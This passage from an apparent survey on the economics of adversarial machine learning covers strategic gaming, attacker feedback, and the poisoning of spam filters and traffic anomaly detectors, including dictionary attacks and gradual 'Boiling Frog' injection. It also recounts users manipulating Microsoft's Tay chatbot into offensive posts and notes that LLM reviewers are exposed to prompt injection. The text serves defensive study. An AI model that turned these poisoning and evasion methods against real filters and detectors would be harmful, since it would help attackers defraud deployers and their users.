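Users also make mistakes. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, asked 100 people to divide ten hours of work between parts of a college application, and showed them how heavily the algorithm weighted each part. When the weights were similar, 35 of 52 people found the best answer. When the weights differed, 6 of 48 did, and most of the others put too little time into the most important part. The participants had nothing at stake and might have tried harder with their own applications. These mistakes do not always help the deployer, since qualified people who make them can fail to meet a threshold that the deployer has raised to counter gaming.

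Language models may make it easy for applicants to get good advice on raising their scores. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, simulated 1,000 applicants in each of five settings, including hiring and loans, and had them follow advice from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. The models did not see the decision rule, yet on average their advice raised scores about as much as the theoretical best response. The simulated applicants followed the advice exactly, which real applicants may not do. Still, keeping a rule secret seems to offer less protection when applicants can ask a chatbot what a lender is likely to reward.

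### Gaming and improvement

Some changes that users make are good for everyone. A student who studies for an admissions test gets a better score and also knows more. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) classes a change as improvement if it causes a better true outcome, and as gaming if it changes only the prediction. Telling them apart requires knowing what the outcome would have been if the same person had changed only those features, which no deployer can observe directly.

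Paying down a debt just before applying for a loan is a hard case. Suppose an applicant owes $4,000 on a credit card with a $5,000 limit and pays off $3,500 a week before she applies. The lender sees her balance fall from 80% of the limit to 10%. If the money came from her salary and she keeps the balance low, she owes less and is a safer borrower. If her brother lent her the money, her total debt has not changed. If she runs the card up again once the loan arrives, she is a safer borrower for only about a week.

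In their simulation, Xie and colleagues counted a lower debt ratio as real improvement and lower use of credit lines as gaming, and assumed that a unit of effort moves the use of credit lines four times as far. But one card payment can lower both. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) points out that the same visible change can have different root causes, so labeling the feature itself as improvement or gaming can be meaningless. A lender can partly tell the two apart by looking at a year of balances instead of one, because a loan from a brother is harder to keep up for that long.

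Deployers want to encourage real improvement, but according to earlier work described in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026), they can do so only if some way of improving raises an applicant's score more per dollar than every way of gaming. If real improvement costs $80 per point and gaming costs $50, a rational applicant games, and moving the cutoff does not change that. The lender has to drop the feature that is cheap to fake or give it less weight. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) reports that identifying such features is at least as hard as establishing cause and effect in general, but proposes that a deployer can learn which features matter by watching what happens after users change them.

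### Training against opponents with their own aims

Strategic users want one particular decision, and so do most criminals. Much research on robust models instead assumes an opponent who gains from every mistake. In adversarial training, for example, developers train a classifier on inputs that they have altered to cause as many errors as possible. Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024) argued in *Adversaries with Incentives* that this sacrifices accuracy to defend against attacks that nobody would want to make. They gave the opponent a utility u(y, y′), equal to 1 if the opponent gains from having an input of class y judged as y′ and 0 otherwise. Someone who tampers with road signs to disrupt traffic, for instance, gains more from turning "stop" into "yield" than from many other swaps. The developer lists the utilities that seem plausible, called an incentive uncertainty set, and trains against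 the worst opponent on the list. If the list contains every possible utility, the method becomes ordinary adversarial training.

Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. A normally trained network classified 93.1% of unaltered pictures correctly. An adversarially trained network, which is prepared for the worst case, classified 79.8% correctly, 13.3 points lower. When attackers wanted one specific wrong answer for each class, training with knowledge of those targets did 6 to 10 points better on average than adversarial training.

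Less specific knowledge also helped. When the developers knew only that the opponent wanted animals classified as vehicles or the reverse, accuracy under attack rose from 67.4% to 73.4%, and accuracy on unaltered pictures from 79.8% to 85.1%. The gain was smaller, from 49.6% to 52.5%, when the opponent wanted mistakes within a category, such as a dog classified as a cat. Preparing for the wrong goal reduced accuracy. Against an opponent who would accept any error, the network prepared for animal–vehicle swaps scored 33.4%, compared with 45.5% for adversarial training. The researchers invented all of these opponents, and no one has a real motive to get a photograph of a dog misclassified. The experiments show how much it helps to know an attacker's motive, but developers still have to find out what it is.

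In *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024) repeat an older argument that a fraudster's profit from phished accounts is not simply the reverse of a filter's accuracy. They trained classifiers on the earliest 2,000 messages in a collection of real emails from 1993 to 2007, adding spam that a simulated opponent had generated to get past the filter, and tested them on each later year. Up to 2001 these classifiers did no better than ordinarily trained ones, and generally did worse. In later years they did better, and a similar pattern appeared with fake Amazon reviews. The best results came when the simulated spam was only 5% or 7.5% as plentiful as the real spam in the training set. A share of 25% was nearly always the worst, so overestimating the opponent made results worse here too. The experiments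 did not test a profit motive, because the simulated opponent's goal was the filter's own objective with the labels reversed.

*Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2026) extends training against strategic users to neural networks. In its two-dimensional demonstration, ordinary training left the network "extremely vulnerable" to gaming. The best method moved the decision boundary further from the cases the network should reject, a more flexible version of the lender raising its approval threshold.

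### Tay

Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016. It imitated the writing of a 19-year-old American woman and learned from the people it talked to. Its website included the line "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (IBTimes UK, *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*). Some users fed it racist and sexist messages, and Tay began to post similar ones. Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets. Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, said the company was "deeply sorry" (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*) and blamed a coordinated attack by a subset of people.

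Lee did not explain how the attack worked. PCWorld reported that many people believed users had told Tay to "repeat after me", and that Tay then learned the phrases as well as repeating them. That would make the attack poisoning, whereas if Tay only repeated the phrases, the users had merely found a feature that Microsoft should have left out. Tay also gave offensive answers to ordinary questions, including a denial of the Holocaust, so repetition does not explain everything.

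Nobody seems to have made money from any of this, so Herley's profit condition does not cover it. Putting a dollar value on amusement could make the condition fit, but it could then explain any attack afterwards and would not help predict new ones. For example, if a prankster would have paid $10 for an evening's fun and valued his effort at $5, the attack was profitable, but the only evidence for the $10 is that he carried it out.

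The explanation fits Tay better when it comes to the effort and risk of an attack. Attacking Tay took a free account and a few minutes, with little legal risk. The users did not need to make money from the attack, because their reward was embarrassing a famous company immediately in front of a large audience. Developers can check for these conditions before a launch. Microsoft's similar chatbot in China, Xiaoice, had reportedly held more than 40 million conversations without a major incident. This suggests that the audience matters as well as the technology, though the two systems may also have had different safeguards.

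The pranksters' aim was also easy to guess. Microsoft had expected some abuse, and Tay gave canned answers on certain sensitive topics, such as the police killing of Eric Garner. In Ehrenberg and colleagues' terms, the developers could have narrowed the list of motives without considering money, by asking which outputs a hostile crowd would find funniest or most shocking. Cutting the attackers' income would not have helped, but making the attack more tedious or keeping Tay's replies out of public view might have.

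## Feedback to the attacker and feedback into training

Tay's users saw each reply within seconds, and if the press reports were right, their messages also changed what Tay wrote later. People call both a "feedback loop", but they help an attacker in different ways. Outcome feedback is what an attacker can observe about a model's decision, and how soon. Training feedback occurs when data that outsiders can influence is used in the model's next training round.

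An application can give an attacker feedback without training on his input, or train on his input without giving him feedback. Suppose a company's spam filter never retrains, and its mail server refuses spam with an error message to the sender. A spammer learns immediately whether each message was blocked, but nothing he sends changes the filter. If the filter instead retrains every week on all incoming mail and silently moves spam to a folder, his messages enter the training data, but he cannot see which folder they went to. A free webmail service often has both kinds of feedback, because a spammer can open an account there, see where his messages land and report them as wanted mail.

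### What the attacker can see

To test a webmail provider's filter, a spammer sends a message to his own account and checks whether it reaches the inbox. If it goes to the spam folder, he changes a few words and tries again. According to Huang and colleagues, John Graham-Cumming described an automated version at a conference in 2004, in which a second filter learns from the target filter's results which words make a message look legitimate.

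Spammers have other sources of outcome feedback. They learn from a bounced message that an address does not exist or that a server refused the mail. They learn that someone opened a message when the reader's mail program fetches an image from their server. Barreno and colleagues describe blocking both kinds of feedback as common practice, but add that no provider can close every channel. The researchers also suggest sending false feedback and making the filter's verdicts partly random. For instance, a provider that suspected an account was a spammer's test account could deliver spam to its inbox, and the spammer would then launch a campaign that fails everywhere else. With partly random verdicts, a spammer would learn little from one test, but he can repeat the test, and the randomness may cause mistakes on ordinary mail.

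*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) calls the systems at the other extreme "invisible". Administrators control such a system, and the ordinary users it affects cannot readily tell that it is there. These users may not know whether it made a decision, when, why, or what changed as a result. Facebook's spam defences are an example.

Network intrusion detectors are often invisible too. An alarm goes to an administrator, who may read it the next day and block the suspicious machine, or may do nothing. An intruder who loses his connection cannot tell whether the detector caught him, the administrator noticed something else, or a router failed. If he keeps the connection, he may have evaded the detector, or nobody may have read the alarm yet. This can make testing disguises harder for an intruder than for a spammer, who can try a hundred in an afternoon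 with a test mailbox.

An attacker can exploit a system without seeing its decisions directly. At the 2022 Dagstuhl seminar, Pavel Laskov presented a study of 5G mobile networks in which the attacker controls his own phones but sees the network's decisions only through changes in the radio signals they receive. The study tested six planned uses of machine learning. According to Laskov's summary, which Biggio and colleagues include, such attacks can degrade the models' performance. That might be enough for a saboteur, but an attacker who needs a particular decision, and needs to know that he got it, has less reason to try.

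### The price of a query

One working group at the same seminar looked for a way to measure the effort needed to fool a model from outside. The simplest measure is the number of queries, meaning inputs that the attacker submits to the model. That number depends on how much each answer reveals. A spammer who sees a message's spam score fall from 0.95 to 0.91 knows that his last change helped, but if the filter returns only "spam", he learns nothing until the verdict changes. An attacker can also save queries by building a copy of the model and practising on it, though the group thought that copying a model still took a very large number of queries.

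Providers can limit queries by slowing down or closing accounts that submit many near-copies of the same input. The attacker then has to open more accounts, and the group observed that the defender then faces the familiar problem of detecting fake accounts.

Suppose it takes 10,000 queries to get a pirated film past a copyright filter, and the provider closes an account after 50 test uploads. The attacker needs 200 accounts, which cost him $100 if fake accounts are 50 cents each. If the provider instead closes accounts after five tests and requires a phone number, which raises the price of an account to $5, he needs 2,000 accounts and pays $10,000. Either sum is part of F, the fixed cost of finding a disguise. A spammer as big as Storm, with a disguise that doubled his commission, would recover $100 in about 40 minutes of sending and $10,000 in about three days. Someone who wants to upload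 one film would probably pay $100 at most.

The best way to summarize the number of queries an attack needs also depends on the attacker's goal. The group contrasted a person who has to get a certain film past a copyright filter with one who wants to post nude pictures and does not care which ones get through. It recommended the average or median number of queries for the film and a low percentile for the pictures, because the second attacker can use whichever pictures are easiest. The low percentile may understate his effort. Suppose one picture in ten needs only 100 queries and the rest need thousands. If he cannot tell which are easy, he has to make 100 queries on each of about ten pictures before one gets through, or about 1,000 queries in all, which is ten times the low-percentile figure.

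The group concluded that the average or median number of queries would be a useful measure in most settings, and that other costs were usually too hard to quantify. Two of its members, David Freeman and Kevin Roundy, also co-wrote *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, which gives evidence against relying on query counts alone.

In a public contest in 2021, contestants received the code of ten phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords, and had to alter it without changing how the pages looked. Seven detectors gave each altered page a probability of being phishing, and a page evaded a detector if that probability was below 0.1. Four teams evaded all seven detectors with all ten pages, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries.

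The winning attack used 97% fewer queries than the fourth team's, but the fourth team had probably automated its attack and done little work by hand. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, relied on detailed knowledge of web pages and finished on day 42, the last day. The third-place team was one person, who finished on day 12. That comes to 84 person-days for the winners and 12 for the third-place team, although the winners probably worked for far less time than that, because they had deliberately waited to see how their rivals did. They had originally planned an attack that used many queries, and changed their minds when they saw how few the leader had used.

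Like an account limit, the contest's scoring discouraged queries and pushed skilled people towards methods that take more thought. Such limits work best against attackers who have automated tools but little expertise. They will be less effective if language models can supply that expertise cheaply.

### Poisoning a spam filter

An attacker can use outcome feedback to work around a model and training feedback to change it. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues measured how much mail an attacker would need to send to ruin the SpamBayes spam filter. They imagined an organisation that retrains the filter regularly, perhaps every week, on all the mail its staff receive. The attacker can write whatever he likes in the body of a message, but the organisation labels everything he sends as spam.

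Spam can be harmful training data even when it is correctly labelled. The attack messages advertise nothing and consist of tens of thousands of ordinary words. When SpamBayes trains on them, it raises the spam score of every one of those words.

Suppose the training set has 5,000 messages of each kind, and "meeting" occurs in 1,000 wanted messages and 50 spam messages. The word's score is about 5%, ignoring an adjustment that SpamBayes makes for rare words. After 100 attack messages, it rises to about 13%. A customer's surname that occurs in four wanted messages and no spam goes from 0% to about 96%. A given rare word seldom turns up again, but most wanted messages contain several, and together these can push a message over the threshold.

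The researchers used a public collection of 92,189 emails, in which the wanted mail came largely from the energy company Enron. They trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and added 101 attack messages, or 1% of the total. When the attack used the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, a network of online discussion groups, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of wanted mail. An ordinary English dictionary did less damage because it lacks slang and common misspellings. Barreno and colleagues repeated the Usenet attack in 2010 on inboxes of about 1,000 messages, again at 1%. SpamBayes then sent 24% of wanted mail to the spam folder and labelled 29% "unsure", compared with 0% and 2.5% before the attack. It also caught 99% of real spam, because the attack had made it more likely to classify almost any message as spam.

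The 1% figure is a share of messages, so it understates the size of the attack. Two hundred attack messages contain more than six times as many words as the 10,000 ordinary ones, and a rule against enormous emails would stop them. An attacker could split his word list across shorter messages but would then need many more of them.

Nelson and colleagues also tested an attack on a single message. A contractor who wants to hide a rival's bid could send the customer spam that mentions the rival's name, products and employees. The researchers sent 300 such messages to an inbox of 5,000. When the attacker guessed only 30% of the words in the target message, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the targets, though the test included only 20 targets.

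The contractor has a clearer motive than a spammer. Nelson and colleagues suggest that a spammer might ruin a filter so that its owner switches it off and sees the spammer's advertisements. But the owner would then see every other spammer's advertisements too, so most of the benefit of the attack would go to other spammers. The contractor keeps the whole benefit if he wins the contract.

*Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) reproduces four real emails that resemble these attacks, which is a little evidence that somebody has tried them. The emails contain no advertisement, and three of them are full of rare words, but the senders may have had some other purpose.

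The main defence the group tested is called Reject On Negative Impact. Before adding a message to the training set, the defender trains small filters with and without that message and compares their accuracy on messages whose correct labels are known. If the message makes accuracy much worse, the defender leaves it out. In the 2010 tests, this caught every word-list message, and the filter again delivered 95% of wanted mail.

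The defence has drawbacks even when nobody attacks. It rejected about 3% of ordinary messages, and SpamBayes classified 95% of wanted mail correctly, down from 97%, though it caught 87% of spam, up from 80%. Training took about a hundred times as long with unoptimized code. The defence might also reject the first examples of a new kind of spam because they don't resemble the test messages.

It did much less against the contractor's attack, which harms one future message and hardly affects the test messages. Even when the attacker knew every word of the target, the defence removed only a quarter of his messages, and 79% of the targets still did not reach the inbox as wanted mail.

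Nelson and colleagues also tried adjusting the two thresholds to fit the poisoned scores. No wanted mail then went to the spam folder, but SpamBayes labelled almost all spam "unsure", so users would have had to sort it themselves.

### Shifting what a detector treats as normal

A patient attacker can spread poisoning over several training rounds. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) studied this with traffic data from Abilene, a network that connected American universities. The detector used principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a set of measurements. Because traffic on many links rises and falls together over the day, four patterns described the normal traffic on all 54 links fairly well. The detector subtracted the traffic those patterns accounted for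 and raised an alarm if too much was left over.

An attacker who wants to flood a victim with traffic without triggering an alarm spends the preceding week adding junk traffic along the route the flood will take, adding the most when the route is already busy. This exaggerates the natural swings in the route's traffic. Because the method's patterns follow the largest variation, one of them tilts towards the route, and the detector then treats much of the flood as normal.

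With clean training data, the detector missed 4% of simulated floods. Junk that added an average of 4% to traffic on the route's links doubled that figure, and 10% raised it to 24%. (Huang and colleagues later gave 28% for the same increase.)

The gradual version, called "Boiling Frog", needs less junk at any one time. Every week the detector discards the traffic it has flagged and retrains on the rest. A small amount of junk passes as normal and slightly widens the range that the next version accepts, so more can pass the following week. When the attacker increased the volume by 5% a week for three weeks, his chance of escaping detection reached 50%. Increases of 1% or 2% a week took many weeks to have the same effect, but were harder to notice.

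*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), a later paper by the same group, explains that the weeks in the gradual test were simulated. Abilene's real traffic changed so much from week to week that the detector did not work consistently even without an attack, so the researchers generated steady artificial traffic that resembled one real week. They argue that the detector's failure is more serious because steady traffic should be an easy case. That is a fair criticism of the detector, but the artificial traffic makes the 50% a poor estimate of what an attacker would achieve on a real network. The attacker would also need to control a router or several customers' machines where the route begins.

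ANTIDOTE is also the name of the paper's defence. A few extreme values can distort the original method's measure of variation, so the defence uses one based on medians instead. The average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 is 22, but the median is 3, and it would still be 3 if the last number were a million.

On clean data the new detector did about as well as the old one, and Nelson reports that 10% junk affected it only slightly. With moderate amounts of junk, the old detector came close to guessing at random. Protection therefore reduced accuracy on clean data hardly at all here, although Barreno and colleagues warn that it generally does reduce accuracy. The drawback was mostly extra engineering work. The researchers had no efficient way to calculate the new patterns exactly, so they used an approximate search. They also had to replace the rule for setting the alarm threshold, because the old rule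 would have flagged too much normal traffic.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A third feedback loop can occur without an attacker. Suppose a bank's model predicts that a borrower is likely to default, so the bank charges her a higher interest rate. The higher payments make her more likely to default. When the bank retrains the model on the outcome, the data seem to confirm the prediction. "Performative Prediction" (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave this effect its name.

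Stationarity fails here, because the data depend on the model in use. If θ stands for the model's settings, D(θ) is the distribution of data that appears once people respond to that model. The model's true average error, which the paper calls performative risk, is

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

where ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction on the case Z. Changing θ changes both the predictions and the cases. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that it brings about itself, so that retraining leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.

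Suppose a bank predicts the same default rate θ for all borrowers and sets its interest rate accordingly, and the true default rate is then 5% + 0.5θ. If the bank starts by predicting 5%, 7.5% of borrowers default. It retrains and predicts 7.5%, and 8.75% default. With further retraining, the prediction approaches 10%, where it would match the outcome. If the effect were 1.2θ instead of 0.5θ, each round of retraining would raise the prediction by more than the last, until nearly everyone defaulted. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain assumptions about the loss function, repeated retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model.

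The stable prediction is not always the best one. Under squared error, the 10% prediction has a performative risk of 0.09. A prediction of 0% has a risk of only 0.05, even though it would be wrong because 5% of borrowers would still default. The risk is lower because fewer people default when the bank charges them less, and outcomes are easier to predict when they are nearly all the same. The bank would never learn this from its data, because retraining always leads back to 10%.

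Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction, but in the bank example nobody adjusts anything on purpose. The defaults are real and the labels are correct, so a defence that looks for suspicious training examples would find none. The bank would have to vary its interest rates experimentally to find out how many of the defaults they cause. Systems that retrain on their users' clicks can have a similar problem.

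### How often to retrain

Outcome feedback makes an application more attractive to attackers because it makes a disguise easier to find and lets them confirm that it works before they commit to a campaign. Training feedback mainly increases the damage, since one poisoned training round changes the verdicts on everybody's mail. By itself it attracts attackers less, because the poisoner has to do the work up front, wait for the next training round, and often cannot see whether the attack worked. Performative effects can do as much damage as an attack, but they give outsiders no particular reason to start one.

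The two kinds of feedback are most dangerous together. An attacker who is poisoning the training data can use a test account to check his progress after each training round and stop when he has done enough. Huang and colleagues point out that webmail users may also mislabel messages on purpose, whereas someone who filters only his own mail has little reason to do this. Honest users notice and report spam in the inbox but seldom look through the spam folder for wanted mail, so an attack that blocks wanted mail may go uncorrected for longer than one that lets spam through.

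Defenders have to retrain anyway, because software and malware change. *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, by Yudin, Reddy and colleagues, lists new applications and newly discovered malware among the reasons intrusion detectors go out of date. In another talk at the 2022 Dagstuhl seminar, Fabio Pierazzi reported that even the best detectors of malicious Android apps quickly got worse when researchers tested them on apps newer than their training data.

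Frequent retraining also hurts spammers. The $1,000 disguise that would have doubled Storm's commission would have earned the spammer about $3,500 if the filter took a day to learn to catch it. If the filter took six hours, he would have earned about $875 and lost money.

But each round of retraining gives a patient poisoner another chance to move the model. The three-week attack on the traffic detector might take three days if the detector retrained daily and accepted the same 5% step each time.

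How much old data the defender keeps also affects how easily an attacker can move the detector. The detector that draws a sphere around its average keeps every point it has accepted, so an attacker needs about 19,000 points to move it by three radii. If it instead discarded its old data and retrained on each new batch of 1,000 accepted points, the attacker could put a whole batch on the edge and move the centre by one radius per round, so three radii would take only 3,000 points. But a detector that keeps all its data adapts more and more slowly to changes in legitimate data. Discarding old data has another drawback, which a different Dagstuhl group discussed. A malware detector that developers update only on recent examples can lose its ability to recognise older ones, and attackers could then reuse old tricks.

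Frequent retraining is safest when the labels come from people the attacker cannot influence, such as analysts who examine each suspicious file. Pierazzi called this kind of labelling extremely costly in security. A defender who cannot afford it has to let the previous model or the users choose the labels, and an attacker can manipulate either.

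## The business case for using and defending a model

Whether a defender can afford analysts to label its data, or any other protection, depends on the business case for the model. The choices that make a model profitable for the defender to run often also give attackers a financial reason to mislead it.

Suppose an online shop receives 400,000 refund requests a year, and each one takes $3 of a clerk's time. A model that decides every request by itself saves $1.2 million a year in clerks' time. It also removes the clerks, who would have noticed forty customers telling the same story about a broken kettle. A fraudster who finds a story that the model accepts can reuse it, as a spammer reuses a disguise that gets past a filter. The high volume also helps hide him, because 400 false requests are one in a thousand at this shop but would stand out at a shop that received 1,000 requests a year.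 Paying refunds at once, with no way to take the money back, pleases honest customers but also lets the fraudster keep everything he gets.

Deployers that expect expensive mistakes usually keep people involved in the decision, so an attacker gains less by misleading the model. Intrusion detection is the best-known example.

### What errors cost

*Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) tries to explain why network operators seldom used intrusion detectors based on machine learning, although researchers had been proposing them for years. Machine learning had succeeded in other commercial uses, and one difference was how much harm a mistake does. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses little more than the chance to recommend a better one. A spam filter that discards wanted mail does real harm, but one that lets spam through mostly annoys people, so a provider can set the filter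 to deliver anything doubtful. In intrusion detection, both kinds of error are serious, because every false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a single missed break-in can compromise a whole organisation.

Intrusions are also rare. If a detector checks a million connections a day, ten of them malicious, and it catches all ten but wrongly flags one harmless connection in 1,000, it raises about 1,010 alarms, of which 99% are false. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would occupy 21 analysts for a working day. A spam filter with the same false positive rate would misplace one wanted message in 1,000, and no analysts would need to review its decisions.

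Sommer and Paxson named other obstacles, such as the great variety of normal traffic and the difficulty of telling an operator what an alarm means, so the consequences of errors explain only part of the slow adoption.

Learned tools have spread a good deal since then, though mostly as an addition to hand-written rules. Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners in 2021 and 2022 for *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*. Fourteen had used or built learned tools, and ten used them together with rules. One estimated that rules could handle over 90% of detection, leaving the rest to models. False alarms were still the main complaint, and one manager said that customers annoyed by them would throw a tool out immediately. Practitioners gave less weight to missed attacks when choosing a tool, partly because they expected their other tools to catch them. Buyers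 may also care more about false alarms because they see every one but may never learn of a missed attack.

Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, surveyed 444 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks. Of these, 79% used AI or machine learning tools, but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow. The question covered any such tool, so the 79% probably includes analysts who only ask a chatbot for help. In Crowley's *SANS SOC Survey 2025*, respondents were most satisfied with endpoint detection, which is software that watches individual computers, and least satisfied with two of the three kinds of AI tool. Endpoint products may also contain learned detectors, so this is not a clean comparison between AI and other tools.

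Many centres still rely on rules to detect attacks on networks. Teuwen, Zambon and Allodi (2026), in *How It's Made*, describe Suricata, which compares traffic with written signatures of known threats, as the de facto standard. In their workshops, experienced people wrote rules that were hardly better than those of novices, which suggests that writing rules takes little experience. But participants had trouble writing rules that also worked on traffic they had not seen, and learned detectors are meant to fill that gap.

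Practitioners are also reluctant to let language models make decisions. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners between January 2025 and April 2026. The interviewees valued language models for tasks such as writing reports, but most rejected them for detecting and analysing incidents. They blamed their organisations' lack of readiness more than the models, so better models alone may not change their minds.

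All this limits what an intruder gains by fooling a learned detector, since he often has to get past rules and analysts as well. Because customers tolerate few false alarms, he could instead provoke so many that the customer switches the detector off. That would be an availability attack with a clear motive, though none of these studies describes a case.

### When a hardened model pays for itself

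Hardening means training a model to resist adversarial inputs, for instance by adversarial training, and it usually costs some accuracy on ordinary inputs. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, compare the two costs. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by hardening. An ordinary error costs c_n and a successful attack costs c_a. Leaving training costs aside, the two models are equally expensive when

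c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) + c_a p = c_n(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + c_a p(1 − A + z)

The left side is the ordinary model, which makes its usual errors on honest inputs and falls for every attack. The right side is the hardened model, which makes more errors on honest inputs but falls for attacks only as often as it makes other errors. Subtracting c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) from both sides and collecting the terms in c_a gives c_a p(A − z) = c_n(1 − p)z. Hardening breaks even when

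c_a / c_n = (1 − p)z / (p(A − z))

and it pays if a successful attack costs more than that, relative to an ordinary error.

If both errors cost the same, the condition reduces to z = Ap, where z is the accuracy lost to hardening, A is the original model's accuracy and p is the share of inputs that are attacks. A model that is 95% accurate and faces one attack in every 100 inputs can then lose at most 0.95 percentage points, so the hardened version must be at least 94.05% accurate. If hardening lowers accuracy by five points and only one input in 1,000 is an attack, hardening is worthwhile only if a successful attack costs more than about 55 times as much as an ordinary error. In a million inputs, the hardened model would make 49,950 more ordinary errors and stop 900 of the 1,000 attacks. At $10 per ordinary error, the extra errors would cost $499,500, so each successful attack would have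 to cost more than $555 to justify hardening.

Hardening also makes training more expensive. Raff and colleagues say that it can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. If successful attacks in the last example cost $1,000 each, the hardened model saves about $400,000 per million inputs. If ordinary training costs $1,000, the extra training costs roughly $100,000 to $1 million, which takes 250,000 to 2.5 million inputs to recover. Each retraining adds this cost again, so hardening suits deployers that make a great many decisions.

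In the image experiments by Ehrenberg and colleagues, hardening lowered the network's accuracy on unaltered pictures by 13.3 points (z), to 79.8%. With equal costs, hardening would be worthwhile only if more than 14% of inputs were attacks. The equation also favors hardening by assuming that the hardened network would stop 79.8% of attacks. If it stopped only 45.5%, its score against an opponent who would accept any error, the break-even point would rise to about 23%.

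In some applications, though, an attack costs far more than an ordinary error. Raff and colleagues give the example of a loan that a model wrongly approves. An ordinary borrower may still repay, or a court may force him to, but an attacker may have moved the money to a country that will not cooperate. Suppose an error on an honest applicant costs the bank $1,000 on average and a fraudulent loan costs $10,000. If the model is 95% accurate and hardening it lowers accuracy by five percentage points, hardening saves money once attacks exceed about 0.55% of applications.

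### Attackers respond to the defence

The formula's weakest assumption is that p is fixed. Attackers who want money choose targets they expect to profit from, so p depends on how well the deployer defends the model. If one fraudster finds a trick that works on an unhardened model, he will repeat it and others may copy him. If p rose from 0.1% to 1%, the break-even ratio would fall from about 55 to 5.5, and a deployer that relied on last year's p would be wrong to leave the model unhardened.

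Hardening may also drive attackers away, which the formula leaves out. The omission matters little if the hardened model stops 90% of attacks, since the ratio would fall only from 55 to 50 even if every attacker left. If the hardened model stops only half of attacks, the ratio is 100 when all the attackers stay and 50 when they all leave.

The calculation also assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, which makes hardening look better than it is. Raff and colleagues cite tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of a model succeeded at most 33% of the time. If a third of attacks succeed against the ordinary model and a tenth against the hardened one, the ratio rises from 55 to about 217.

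Raff and colleagues recognise that p can change. They argue that redesigning the system around a model reduces attacks, and warn that if a company improves only its standard security, fooling its model will eventually become the easiest way in.

A deployer also has to estimate p, which is difficult because the model misses successful evasions. Raff and colleagues recommend having people carefully check a random sample of the model's decisions. If reviewers check 3,000 decisions and find no attacks, the deployer can be about 95% confident that p was below 0.1% at the time of sampling. This works only if the reviewers can recognise an attack.

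### Defences outside the model

A deployer can often make an attack unprofitable without changing the model. Raff and colleagues think this generally costs less than hardening the model, though they concede that it can inconvenience users and create extra work for developers.

Delaying a payment gives the bank time to notice fraud before the money leaves. Holding $1,000 for a day costs only about 14 cents in interest at 5% a year, but a builder may refuse to start work until he is paid, and customers may move to a faster bank. The bank can reduce the inconvenience by delaying only the first payment to each recipient, but a thief might then send a small payment first and a large one a few days later.

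When payments can be reversed, a thief can keep less of what he steals, which is why he needs money mules. Reversals also shift some of the risk to honest recipients, such as a seller who has already shipped the goods and may lose both the goods and the money. Customers can also dispute payments they really made, so someone has to judge each dispute. If a model does this, it becomes a target too.

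**Identity checks** make each attempt more expensive and make it harder for someone who has been caught to return. They also put off honest people. If a shop gains 50,000 customers a year, each worth $40, and a document check drives away 2% of them, it loses $40,000 on top of the price of the checks. The check may itself rely on machine learning. Fraudsters took $77 million from a Chinese tax office by fooling its facial recognition with stolen photographs and deepfakes. Raff and colleagues suggest fingerprints or, better, registering people in person and giving them a cryptographic key.

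**Human review** of every decision cancels the saving from automation. The shop with 400,000 refund requests could pay clerks $60,000 a year to check the 5% that the model rates most suspicious, but a fraudster who can mislead the model about a refund can probably also avoid looking suspicious. Checking a random 2% costs $24,000, and he cannot influence which requests the clerks see. If he sends 100 requests, the chance that a clerk sees at least one is 87%, though a customer who cheats only once will probably escape. Hardening the refund model at a loss of two points of accuracy would cause about 8,000 more errors a year. At $15 each, they would cost $120,000, five times as much as the random checks.

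A language model could review every request for much less than a clerk, but it would be open to prompt injection because it would read text that the claimant wrote. Thurner and colleagues left prompt injection off the list of risks they showed to practitioners, who kept raising it anyway. The practitioners also worried that people would rely too much on the models and miss attacks. If a clerk approves whatever the model recommends, the clerk's review costs money but adds little protection.

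Sometimes the deployer cannot control the system around the model. Antivirus software, for example, runs on customers' own computers, where an attacker can take it apart and test disguised malware against it. Raff and colleagues regard hardening the model as one of the few remedies in such cases. They also think governments, banks, and companies that supply models for other firms' products should take hardening seriously.

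### Who bears the loss

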